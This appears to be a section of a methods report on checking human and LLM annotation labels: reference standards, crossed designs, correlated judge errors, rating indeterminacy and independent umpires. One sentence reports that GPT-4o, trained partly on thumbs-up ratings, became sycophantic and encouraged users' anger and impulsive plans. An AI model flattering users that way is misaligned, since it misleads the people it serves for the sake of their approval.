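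The FDA accepts this design if the third test is a proper reference standard and the analysis takes account of the sampling. Hawkins and colleagues show that the design can also reduce the number of exact tests needed. In their example, testing 200 patients from each combination of results, 800 in all, gives the same precision as testing about 1,450 patients chosen without regard to their earlier results. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, however, call for further research on whether sampling the agreements removes enough of the bias. If human reviewers replace the exact test, the sample can reveal only the shared errors that the reviewers recognize.

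Recent corrections often lack a random sample. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which revises a benchmark of questions about long documents, looked for errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but apparently got wrong. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark's overall error rate remains unknown without a random audit.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, used several models to flag questions where at least half of them picked the same answer against the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the flagged questions against authoritative sources and found the key wrong in 23.8%. That figure applies only to the flagged questions it checked, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The sources make GPT-5.4's review more useful than another model's unsupported opinion, but GPT-5.4 could still misread the sources in the same way as the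 other models.

Developers who compare two labelers should also let both of them prompt corrections. Suppose that H, M and the author of the key are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, and that reviewers are always right:

| Items under review | Number | H's score | M's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Those where M disagrees with the key | 180 | 89.2% | 91.0% |
| Those where H disagrees with the key | 180 | 91.0% | 89.2% |
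| Those where either disagrees with the key | 270 | 90.1% | 90.1% |

If developers correct errors in the key only where M disagrees with it, every remaining error is one that M shares, which gives M an unearned lead of 1.8 points. If they also correct errors where H disagrees, the only errors left are ones both labelers made, so neither gains an advantage. For yes-or-no labels, this is true even if M originally shared many more errors with the key than H did. To compare two trained models, developers can correct the key in the same way, using both models' disagreements with it.

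Reviewing every item avoids the selection problem. *HLE-Verified* (2026) did this for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of hard questions from many fields. Experts, with some checks by models, examined every question and answer and confirmed 668 items as correct. For another 1,143 items that they considered fixable, two experts made independent repairs before a final decision. This takes far more work than reviewing only disagreements, and the model checks could still influence the experts.

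The FDA also recommends publishing the original comparison alongside the third test's results, instead of merging them into one corrected table. For a benchmark, developers could report each model's score on the old key and how often the reviewers sided with the model. Readers could then see how much of a model's new score depends on the reviewers' decisions.

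## Must human judgment be the standard?

Developers who correct a benchmark usually let people decide which label is right. Whether people should have the last word depends on the target, which may be a fact, the opinion of a particular group, or a written rule. "Better than human" means something different in each case.

### Three kinds of target

Some labels record facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes its tests or what dose a formula gives for a patient's weight and kidney function. A machine is better than people at labeling these facts if its answers are correct more often, and a developer can check this by running the program or the formula. When GPT-4 mistook a patient's hemoglobin for albumin in MedCalc-Bench, its answer would have been wrong even if every doctor had agreed with it. However, such facts may not cover everything the developer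 cares about. A program can pass its tests and still not do what its users want, and people have to choose which dosage formula to use.

If the target is whether readers find a passage useful, their collective opinion is the standard, but a machine can predict that opinion better than a single reader can. Suppose readers split 70 to 30 on each of 100 passages, and the correct label is the majority's view. A reader picked at random will agree with the majority on about 70 passages, while a machine that has learned what most readers want might agree on 90, which would make it the better labeler.

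Other targets depend on a guideline. When people outline objects in photographs, they must decide whether a cyclist's outline includes the bicycle. Neither choice is a mistake unless a guideline settles the question, and then a machine is better than people if it follows the guideline more faithfully. This is plausible when the guideline is long, as with Google's instructions for rating search results, which run to more than 170 pages. Some rules can be applied without a judge. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news search service that always prefers the latest version of a story, so publication dates show which of two results is better. A labeler that correctly follows a bad rule has not made a labeling error.

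Many labels combine all three. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) discusses the search query "do lemons cure cancer?" and a page that recommends lemons as a treatment. The page's label depends on whether lemons cure cancer, which is a question of fact, and on whether searchers would find the page useful, since some may want to know where the rumor comes from. It also depends on whether the guideline lets a false page count as relevant. Faggioli and colleagues would mark the page as non-relevant, but two labelers who disagree about it could be disagreeing about any of these questions.

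### The dispute over search evaluations

Search researchers have argued about replacing human judges since early 2023, partly because human judgments are expensive. For one set of 50 queries at TREC, assessors spent more than 700 hours judging about 86,000 documents, which cost about $15,000. Faggioli and colleagues paid $112 to have GPT-3.5 judge 10,828 passages from a later TREC evaluation. Its labels agreed only weakly with the assessors' (a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.52 between two sets of human judgments in an earlier experiment), but the same search system ranked first whether GPT-3.5's labels or the assessors' were used.

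Faggioli and colleagues gave arguments for and against using LLMs to judge relevance. In favor, they argued that an LLM does not get bored, is not influenced by the documents it judged earlier, and has often seen more information about a subject than most assessors have. Against, they argued that "LLMs are not people" and that a search engine exists to serve people. They also granted that machines might come to judge relevance better than people, but researchers who use human labels as the gold standard could not detect this. Most of the group opposed full automation.

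In 2024, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for comparing search systems. It also tested two compromises, in which assessors either corrected GPT-4o's grades or judged only the passages that GPT-4o had not rejected. Neither produced rankings clearly closer to the fully manual ones than fully automatic judging did, so the human effort seemed to bring little benefit.

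Clarke and Dietz, who had both worked on the 2023 paper, replied that human relevance judgments are "privileged precisely because they are created by humans". They argued that only people can supply a gold standard for usefulness, because only people do the tasks that a search engine is meant to support. In their view, an LLM that grades passages is just another ranking method, and its close agreement with people shows that it may be a good one.

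### Whose judgment counts?

Clarke and Dietz's argument is strongest for usefulness, which is what they were writing about. It does not extend to facts, since a person's word does not make a calculation correct. It also does not settle the question for targets defined by rules, because a machine may follow the rules better than people do, even though people usually write them.

Even there, it supports the authority of the person searching, not of someone hired to guess what that person wanted. Thomas and colleagues reserve "gold" for judgments by people who know the topic and actually had the need behind the query. Anyone else is a substitute, as an LLM is. TREC's assessors have often written the queries themselves and judged the results later, which comes close to this ideal. But the queries in the 2024 evaluation came from Bing's search logs, and the assessors chose the ones that interested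 them, so by this definition they were substitutes too.

An LLM can be a better substitute for gold labels than hired judges are. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work, also led by Thomas, in which an LLM agreed with gold labels more often than hired judges did. Most of these researchers work at Microsoft, which has used LLMs in evaluating Bing since late 2022, so they are not neutral. But it was the right kind of test, because the gold labels came from neither the LLM nor the hired judges.

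The searchers' own judgments also have limits. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which judges who saw two nearly identical documents for the same query gave them the same label only 76% to 85% of the time. People's honest opinions may not be what a developer wants to measure, either. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, but it also wanted the model to be safe. The model became sycophantic, for instance by encouraging users' anger and impulsive plans.

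Human judges can also apply the wrong criteria. Links between pages are extremely useful for web search, but in early TREC evaluations of web search, several teams concluded that link information did not help or even made results worse. Thomas and colleagues blame the tasks and relevance criteria, which did not represent how people used the web. More careful assessors would not have solved this problem.

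Clarke and Dietz also object that an LLM should not evaluate a system that uses the same LLM, a problem their own TREC entry illustrated. This holds for all three kinds of target, but the danger comes from using the same judge twice, whether human or machine. Thomas and colleagues compare it to asking a human assessor to rank the results and then scoring that ranking with the same assessor's labels.

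### What agreement can show

*A Large-Scale Study* bases its case for replacing human assessors with an LLM on how closely the automatic rankings match the manual ones. If the labels record facts, this is a poor test, because a machine that copied people's mistakes would pass it. If they record usefulness, agreement with assessors matters only as far as the assessors predict what searchers want, and if they apply a guideline, only as far as the assessors follow it. Close agreement can therefore support the study's main claim, that an LLM is a cheap replacement for the assessors, but it can't show that the LLM is more accurate than they are.

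Disagreement alone proves just as little. Thomas and colleagues object to the common argument that LLM judges must be worse than human judges because the two disagree. Nobody can tell which is wrong without testing both against something better.

Three disagreements from *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* show how much the reasons can differ:

- One query asked "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". The assessor gave the top grade to a document about people of Eastern European Jewish descent, while Umbrela, the GPT-4o tool, rejected it. The searcher probably meant the east coast of the United States, so this looks like a human error, and the researchers sided with Umbrela.
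- Another query asked what change Marius made in the Roman empire. Umbrela gave the top grade to a list of clues that describe Marius without naming him, and the assessor rejected it. The clues do fit Marius, but a searcher who did not recognize him would get little from them.
- A third query asked how to dispose of electronic devices. Umbrela gave the top grade to a document about recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor rejected it. The answer depends on whether batteries and bulbs count as electronic devices, which a guideline could settle either way.

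All three lower the measured agreement, although only the first looks like a clear mistake. No second assessor judged the same passages, so the study could not show whether two people would have disagreed less often than Umbrela and a person did.

The limit that Faggioli and colleagues described depends on the answer key. Developers can replace human labels with calculated or tested answers when the question is factual. When it is about rules, they can compare disputed labels with the text of the guideline. They can also ask searchers, instead of hired assessors, whether a result is useful. If the key records the searchers' own opinions, a machine can match it but not surpass it.

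### When more than one label is defensible

Sometimes the right people, following the right guideline, still cannot settle on one label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a rater could reasonably accept more than one label, a condition it calls rating indeterminacy. A workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, describes two causes: a task can be ambiguous because it lacks context, such as what a speaker intended, or vague because it uses a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". The passage about bigger tanks for adult goldfish is a similar case, because it only implies that goldfish grow.

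Most labeling tasks still require a single answer, so a difference in convention can look like an error. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 passages are like the one about tanks. When forced to choose, human labelers such as H call 80% of them "not relevant", while machine labelers such as M call 80% of them "relevant". The answer key is correct on the other 900 passages, and H and M each label 810 of them correctly.

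| Key for the 100 open passages | H's score | M's score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of many people like H | 89% | 83% |
| Majority vote of many LLMs like M | 83% | 89% |
| Either label counts as correct | 91% | 91% |

The two labelers, H and M, are equally accurate on items that have a correct answer. H scores six points higher than M against a human-made key and six points lower against a machine-made one, only because people and LLMs tend to choose different labels when an item has no correct answer.

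Collecting more votes does not solve this. When half of the raters call a comment toxic and half do not, they may belong to two camps that are each certain, or they may all find both labels reasonable and pick one at random, and the votes look the same either way. Guerdan and colleagues prove that developers can tell from single answers which labels raters would accept only if the options cover every case, for example by including a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Otherwise, developers have to ask raters to mark every label they would accept.

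In an early version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues show how this can affect the choice of an LLM judge. They compared five LLMs on Civil Comments, a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method picks the LLM that most often agrees with the majority of raters, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But some raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" might also have accepted "toxic", and the data does not show how many. They therefore tried several assumptions about how many would have. Under each one, they counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would have accepted that label, and measured how often each LLM led to the same decision.

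| Assumed share of "not toxic or hard to say" ratings where the rater would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

If the share is 30%, Mistral Small is the best choice, and the usual method's choice does 34% worse (55% compared with 84%). If the share is 20% or less, the usual method picks the best of the five.

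The result reflects the assumption more than the quality of Mistral Small. If Mistral Small gave the same answers in every row, its agreement could rise from 6% to 100% only if it accepted "toxic" for at least 94% of the comments. A judge that always accepted "toxic" would have done about as well. Guerdan and colleagues consider 30% plausible because Claude and Mistral Small accepted both labels 32% and 44% of the time. But the other three LLMs did so only 4% to 11% of the time, and none of these figures measures what people would accept.

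The problem extends beyond toxicity. In the published version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues report that the usual methods selected judges that did up to 31% worse than those selected by asking for every acceptable label.

When more than one label is defensible, the people who use the labels decide how to treat the case. One moderator may want to remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading, while another removes only the clearly toxic ones. Either policy can become a written rule, and labels that break it are then real errors. Accepting every defensible label also has a drawback: careless raters may accept a label that is wrong, and then a labeler's identical mistake won't be counted as an error.

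Few relabeling experiments collect the information needed to separate errors from cases where more than one label is acceptable. For example, the crowd workers who judged whether TikTok comments were hostile answered only yes or no. Their answers don't show how many of the comments they marked as not hostile were harmless on any reading, and how many they would also have accepted as hostile.

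## What can comparing labelers with one another reveal?

Even without trusted answers, the rate at which human and machine labels disagree limits how much more accurate one set can be. When GPT-5.5 relabeled the word-sense corpus SemCor, it disagreed with the human labels on about 21% of the words. The two sets can differ in accuracy only on those words, so GPT-5.5's labels could be at most about 21 percentage points more or less accurate than the human ones. Narrowing this range takes more comparisons or assumptions.

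### Scoring both models on both sets of labels

Suppose H and M each label both the training items and the test items. A developer trains one model on H's labels and one on M's, then scores each model against both sets of test labels. This crossed design gives four scores, for example:

| | Scored on human labels | Scored on machine labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 84 | 76 |
| Trained on machine labels | 80 | 90 |

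Each model outscores the other when the test labels come from the same source as its training labels, so a developer who ran only one of the two tests would get a clear answer that might be wrong.

A simple model treats each score as a sum. It includes the quality of the trained model (*q*), how easy the test labels are to match (*e*) and, where training and test labels have the same source, a matching advantage (*m*):

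- *q*<sub>H</sub> + *e*<sub>H</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub> = 84
- *q*<sub>H</sub> + *e*<sub>M</sub> = 76
- *q*<sub>M</sub> + *e*<sub>H</sub> = 80
- *q*<sub>M</sub> + *e*<sub>M</sub> + *m*<sub>M</sub> = 90

If we add the two same-source scores and subtract the other two, everything cancels except the matching advantages, which sum to 84 + 90 − 76 − 80 = 18 points.

The four scores do not show how these 18 points divide between H and M. On the human labels, the machine-trained model trails by 4 points, which is its true lead in quality minus *m*<sub>H</sub>. On the machine labels it leads by 14, which is its true lead plus *m*<sub>M</sub>. Therefore:

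- *q*<sub>M</sub> − *q*<sub>H</sub> = *m*<sub>H</sub> − 4 = 14 − *m*<sub>M</sub>

If neither advantage is negative, M's lead in quality can be anywhere from −4 to 14 points. It is 5, the average of the two columns, only if the two advantages are equal. A developer who reports the average is therefore assuming equal advantages, perhaps without noticing.

The machine-trained model's true lead always lies between its measured leads on the two sets of test labels. If it leads on both, it is the better model, however the advantages are split between the two models. A lead on the human labels is enough to show this, as with the relabeled SemCor, because any advantage there from having training and test labels from the same source can only have helped the human-trained model.

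Real scores do not add up exactly, because errors in yes-or-no test labels shrink real differences. Even if all errors are independent, a 10-point lead in accuracy appears as 8 points on labels that are 90% accurate and as 9 points on labels that are 95% accurate. The design also cannot detect errors that H and M share, since these appear in both sets of test labels. A third set of test labels that favored neither side would settle the ranking, but a set from another LLM may favor M.

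### Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods

In 1959, Campbell and Fiske worked out the logic of the crossed design for psychological tests, proposing that researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. Suppose employees and their supervisors both rate the employees' diligence and friendliness. The two sets of diligence ratings should correlate. But if employees' self-ratings of diligence correlate even more strongly with their self-ratings of friendliness, the self-ratings may mostly reflect how favorably people see themselves.

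*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the method to ergonomic assessments, lists the criteria. Repeated measurements of one trait by one method should agree most. Measurements of one trait by different methods should also correlate. That correlation should be stronger than the correlation between different traits, even when those traits are measured by the same method. Assessment center ratings usually fail this last criterion. In a relabeling experiment, human and machine labeling are the two methods, and the matching advantage comes from using the same method twice.

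A recent application shows that methods can correlate well without clearly separating the traits they measure. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) measured six personality traits of AI-simulated users by three methods. Two methods' measurements of the same trait had a significant positive correlation in 99% of 360 tests, but this correlation was higher than those between different traits measured by the same method in only 71%. On two other datasets, respectfulness met every criterion in every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity often failed, possibly because the two are hard to tell apart.

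### Crossed experiments with human and machine labels

Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, ran a full crossed experiment on preferences between two texts. One dataset, P2C, has 5,000 pairs of sentences, for which people and GPT-3 had judged which sentence sounded more positive or more negative. The other, CoBBLEr, has 50 questions, for which people and 15 LLMs had compared answers. Das and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each set of preferences and measured its accuracy:

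| Trained on | Scored on | P2C | CoBBLEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Human preferences | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Human preferences | LLM preferences | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| LLM preferences | Human preferences | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| LLM preferences | LLM preferences | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The additive calculation gives matching advantages that sum to 48 points on P2C and 19 on CoBBLEr. The LLM-trained model's lead could be anywhere from −15 to 33 points on P2C and from −11 to 8 on CoBBLEr. The experiment therefore shows a large matching advantage, but it doesn't show which preferences produce the better model.

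The P2C range means little in any case. In one published example, GPT-3 labels a pair a tie, so there are three possible answers, and random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Scores of 0.33 and 0.34 suggest that each model learned almost nothing that helped with the other source's preferences, so these scores can hardly show a difference in quality.

Das and colleagues write that the model trained on LLM preferences had the highest accuracy overall when scored on LLM preferences, and they suggest that LLM preferences are easier to learn. The accuracy result holds on P2C, but on CoBBLEr the model trained and scored on human preferences did best. They also found that GPT-3's choices on P2C followed emotionally loaded words more than people's did, which would make its choices easier to predict, though not necessarily worse. In one pair, people thought a review calling a place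 "not my #1 pick" was more negative than a sarcastic one about being treated "like crap". GPT-3 chose the sarcastic one, which is at least as defensible.

Several newer experiments fill in only part of the crossed table. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) fills in one column, training models to retrieve accounting rules on either 1,616 human-approved examples or 4,930 examples on which three LLMs had agreed, and testing them on the same items. One of its models scored higher on rules that appeared in training when it was trained on the human examples (6.2 against 4.7), and higher on new rules when it was trained on the LLM examples (40.0 against 36.0). The confidence intervals overlapped in both cases. The LLM training set was also three times as large, so even a clear advantage for it would not have shown that its labels were better.

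*MultiSoc-4D* (2026) trained models only on Claude's labels for Bengali social media posts. These models generally scored lower on human labels than on LLM labels. The paper attributes the gap to the training labels, but the human labels may simply be harder for any model to match. Scoring a model trained on human labels against both sets would have helped to separate these explanations. On hatefulness and sarcasm the two scores were nearly identical, but only because the models mostly answered "no", which matched both sets of labels about equally often.

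Sharma and colleagues scored each model only on labels from its own source. They tried to make the two scores comparable by measuring how far each was above random guessing. On this scale, the model trained on GPT-4's labels for the main distortion in a message scored 0.438, and the one trained on human labels scored 0.257. The adjustment removes the effect of differences in how common each label is, but each model still benefits from being tested on labels from the source it was trained on.

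### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

With stronger assumptions, researchers can use agreement among labelers to estimate each labeler's accuracy. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes the method as estimating how common each label is and how each labeler confuses one label with another, assuming that labelers err independently given the true label. In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests are enough to estimate each test's accuracy if researchers apply both to two populations with different disease rates, and if each test is equally accurate in both populations.

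The simplest case has yes-or-no labels and errors that are independent of one another and of the true label. If two labelers with accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> agree on a share *p* of items, then:

- 2*p* − 1 = (2*a*<sub>1</sub> − 1)(2*a*<sub>2</sub> − 1)

Two labelers give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three labelers give three equations with three unknowns. For H, M and a benchmark B, the solution for H is:

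- (2*a*<sub>H</sub> − 1)² = (2*p*<sub>HM</sub> − 1)(2*p*<sub>HB</sub> − 1) / (2*p*<sub>MB</sub> − 1)

In the earlier example, H is right on 92% of items, M on 88% and B on 90%. If their errors are independent, H and M agree on 81.9% of items, H and B on 83.6%, and M and B on 80.4%. These figures give (2*a*<sub>H</sub> − 1)² = 0.7056, so *a*<sub>H</sub> is 0.92, which matches the accuracy we started with. But 0.08 also solves the equation, because swapping every labeler's right and wrong answers leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so we have to assume that the labelers are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* does something similar by choosing the solution that fits the majority's votes.

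### What happens when labelers share errors

If M's and B's errors have a covariance of 0.03, both are wrong on 42 of 1,000 items instead of 12, and they agree on 86.4% of items. The method attributes the extra agreement to accuracy. It estimates 88% for H and 92% for M, the reverse of their true accuracies, and 94% for B.

This covariance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between M's and B's errors. A weaker correlation is enough to reverse the order, and a stronger one makes the estimates worse:

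| Correlation between M's and B's errors | Estimate for H | Estimate for M | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all estimates correct) | 92.0% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.21 | 89.4% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| 0.31 | 88.4% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| 0.56 | 86.0% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

With three labelers, the method also cannot correct a biased benchmark's ranking of H and M. Dividing the solution for H by the one for M shows that whichever labeler agrees more with B always gets the higher estimate. The method therefore always ranks H and M as the benchmark does, so its ranking is not independent evidence of which labeler is better.

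The correlations of 0.21 and 0.56 in the table come from real AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had LLMs choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with reference labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so these three provide as much as about 1.4 independent judges.

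Wrong reference labels may have inflated the figure of 0.56. If 4% of the labels were wrong, judges that agreed with about 92% of them would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.43 even if their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation among the open models. But those models were right only about 63% of the time, so a few wrong labels had little effect on their correlation.

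*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these shared errors, the judges reported a contradiction that the reference labels did not contain. Some of the errors may therefore reflect a stricter convention about what counts as a contradiction, but the judges' unanimity would still be just as misleading as an estimate of their accuracy.

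Adding a fourth labeler, N, allows a partial check of whether errors are independent. We multiply 2*p* − 1 for H and M by 2*p* − 1 for B and N, then do the same for the other two ways to split the four into pairs. If all errors are independent, the three products are equal, so unequal products mean that some labelers share errors. But the products can also be equal when labelers share errors. Suppose M, B and N are LLMs that are each 88% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56 between any two. The products are equal, yet the method estimates an accuracy of 95% for each LLM and 85% for H, who is really right 92% of the time.

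Real labels can show the same pattern. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unaided crowd workers. If we estimated accuracy from agreement, the crowd would probably rank last of the three, even if its labels were not the least accurate.

Statisticians have tried to model the dependence between tests. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that models with different assumptions about this dependence can all fit the same medical data well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove a more general result in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*. If LLMs' errors can depend on one another in any way, their labels alone are consistent with any share of truly positive items from 0% to 100%, because labels unrelated to the truth could produce the same pattern of agreement.

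A modest amount of outside information about an LLM's accuracy can greatly narrow an estimate of the true share of toxic comments. Suppose the LLM labels 40% of comments as toxic, and a check against trusted answers shows that it catches at least 90% of toxic comments and correctly labels at least 80% of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' formula then puts the true share between 25% and 44%.

Researchers do not always have such outside information. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) reviewed 22 papers that compared LLM measurements with a supposed gold standard. In 12 of them, at least some of that standard came from other computational methods, such as trained classifiers or word lists. According to the review, agreement with these methods is little evidence that the LLM is right unless someone has validated them for the task.

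### Why consistency is not accuracy

A developer can also compare a labeler with itself by running it twice. When two runs give different answers to an item, at most one is right, so runs that agree on a share *p* of items can have an average accuracy of at most (1 + *p*)/2. In the test by Gilardi and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT agreed 97% of the time, which limits their average accuracy to 98.5%. Two crowd workers who agree 56% of the time can average at most 78%. These are only upper limits, because a labeler that makes the same mistakes every time also agrees with itself perfectly.

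*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on choosing the better of two answers. Each pair was shown in both orders, so a judge without position bias should choose the first answer 50% of the time. Qwen 3 8B deviated from 50% by 19.2 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Yet both judges' verdicts were almost identical from run to run, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect. The tests used the setting that makes LLMs least random, so high reliability was easy to achieve.

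Of the 16 judges that took both tests, only these two combined very high reliability with strong position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias (0.4 points). Consistent judges do not usually have this bias, but consistency alone is not enough to tell whether a judge has it. The swap test can detect it without an answer key, because the order of two answers cannot change which is better. However, a judge that always prefers the more confident answer would still pass the swap test.

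*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) trained an AI system to fill in missing parts of pictures, using examples ranked by reward models, which are AI models that score outputs. The paper uses another kind of self-comparison, treating a reward model as unreliable if it does not give high scores to a system trained on its own rankings. This test can expose a reward model that scores erratically, but a strongly biased one would pass easily, because the system trained on its rankings would learn its bias and get higher scores as a result.

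Consistent labels may also measure something other than the target. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, studied 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. Qwen3.5 rated each text for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability, and five runs agreed almost perfectly (above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But its ratings correlated only weakly (0.03 to 0.18) with the same organizations' survey answers on these topics.

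Qwen3.5 may still have read the texts correctly. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina point out that a public submission reflects what an organization chooses to emphasize, and business associations expressed about one point more concern, on a scale from 0 to 5, in their texts than in the survey. The ratings are poor labels for what organizations report in a survey. They may be good labels for what organizations emphasize in public, but the survey cannot establish that.

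In Sharma and colleagues' study, three experts compared GPT-4's labels with the human ones and split evenly between them. But the experts agreed little with one another, with a kappa of only 0.20, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4's repeated runs. One of them rejected both labels in 45% of cases. The even split is therefore weak evidence that the two sets of labels were equally good, because such inconsistent reviewers could easily miss a real difference.

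### Checking a label by rebuilding the text

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes a way to validate LLM labels without human labels. An LLM labels a passage, for instance as negative in sentiment, and then writes 100 new negative passages on a similar subject. A separate program measures their average similarity to the original. The label fails if this average is in the lowest 5% of scores expected for passages written to be negative.

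The method requires the LLM to assign the intended label at least 90% of the time when it labels passages it has written. Passages written for different labels must also differ clearly from one another.

These checks can catch bad labels. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote passages that were supposed to be "mostly negative", it gave only 5% to 7% of them that label, which suggests that the five-point scale was too fine. It also wrongly labeled a passage from a bank's annual report as discussing investments, and that label failed the similarity test.

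Passing is weaker evidence, because the same LLM assigns the label and writes the texts used to check it. Hansen acknowledges that the method would miss an LLM that swaps positive and negative both when labeling texts and when writing them. Such a complete reversal is unlikely, but an LLM may well follow an unusual convention. If it counts routine news about a new factory as positive, it will probably also write about new factories when asked for positive news. The original and new texts will then be similar, so the label will pass.

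The check that different labels produce different texts is also too weak. The paper sets the limit for "too similar" by comparing new passages for the same two labels, and almost any pair of labels would meet a limit set this way. All 55 of these checks in the paper's examples with Claude passed. For a Reddit comment about interest rates that Claude labeled negative, the comment needed an average similarity of 0.575 to the negative passages Claude wrote, and it had 0.580. But passages Claude wrote with other sentiments had an average similarity of 0.611 or 0.612 to those same negative passages, so a typical one would have passed as negative more easily than the comment did.

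A larger test used sentences from financial news that five to eight people each had labeled by their likely effect on the share price. Of 200 sentences, 166 met the prerequisites. Combining Hansen's two samples shows how often Claude's labels passed:

| Claude's label | Passed when people agreed with it | Passed when people chose "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 31 of 50 | 16 of 31 |
| Neutral | 49 of 53 | – |
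| Negative | 24 of 27 | 5 of 5 |

Claude's positive labels passed 62% of the time when people agreed with them and 52% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its negative labels usually passed whether or not people agreed. Passing depended more on which label Claude had chosen than on whether people agreed with it, so a pass is a poor indicator of whether Claude and the human labelers would agree.

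Hansen argues that in some of these disagreements Claude noticed economic meaning that people had missed. For example, Claude labeled a sentence about restructuring costs of about 30 million euros as negative, while most or all of the human labelers chose neutral. Claude may be right, or it may be quicker to assume that news will move a share price. Price changes after such news would be noisy evidence, but they wouldn't come from Claude or the human labelers.

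## What makes an outside check independent, and how large must it be?

The mistakes of an outside check on two labelers, H and M, must not favor one labeler over the other. Glasziou and colleagues recommend a "fair umpire" with this property for medical tests. For yes-or-no labels, only the items where H and M disagree matter. The check is independent if its error rate on those items is about the same when H is right as when M is right.

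Suppose M is right on 60% of the disagreements. An umpire that is wrong on a random 20% of them decides 56% for M. If the umpire is instead wrong on 20% of the items M has right and on none of the others, it decides only 48% for M, and the less accurate labeler wins. Bias can also favor M. If M were right on only 45% of the disagreements, and the umpire wrongly sided with it on 20% of the rest and made no other errors, M would again win 56%. A result of 56% is therefore good evidence for M only if we have reason to think that the umpire doesn't favor either labeler.

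Developers can estimate an umpire's random errors by having two experts judge the same items separately. If each is wrong at random on 20% of yes-or-no items, they will agree on 68%. With *e* for this error rate and *o* for the observed share of disagreements that M wins, M's true share is:

- *p* = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*)

For the umpire with random errors, this gives (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60, or 60%. The same method can't detect a lean, because experts who lean the same way agree with each other. Developers have to judge whether there is a lean from how the check was made, including who made it, what they had seen and which conventions they followed.

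The error rate also has to be measured on disputed items, which tend to be harder. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that LLMs labeled the same way, and substantially less often on texts that LLMs labeled differently.

### Where independent answers can come from

| Check | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
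| Recorded outcomes | Low if a record exists | The outcome may differ from the target |
| Answers a program can compute | Low once someone has written the program | Few targets are computable, and a bug affects every item it touches |
| Items with planted errors | Moderate | Planted errors may not resemble natural ones |
| Blinded experts | High | Experts may share one labeler's habits |
| An LLM from another family | Very low | It may share M's errors |

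**Recorded outcomes.** *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* (Törnberg, 2024) compared guesses of a politician's party, each based on a single Twitter message, with the politician's actual party. The United States sample was 500 messages that senators posted in the two months before the 2020 election, half from each party. The guesses came from GPT-4, three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields, and ten crowd workers per message.

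| Labeler | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.4 |
| Majority of the three experts | 86.0 |
| Most common answer of the ten crowd workers | 85.4 |
| Average expert | 83.0 |
| Average crowd worker | 80.4 |

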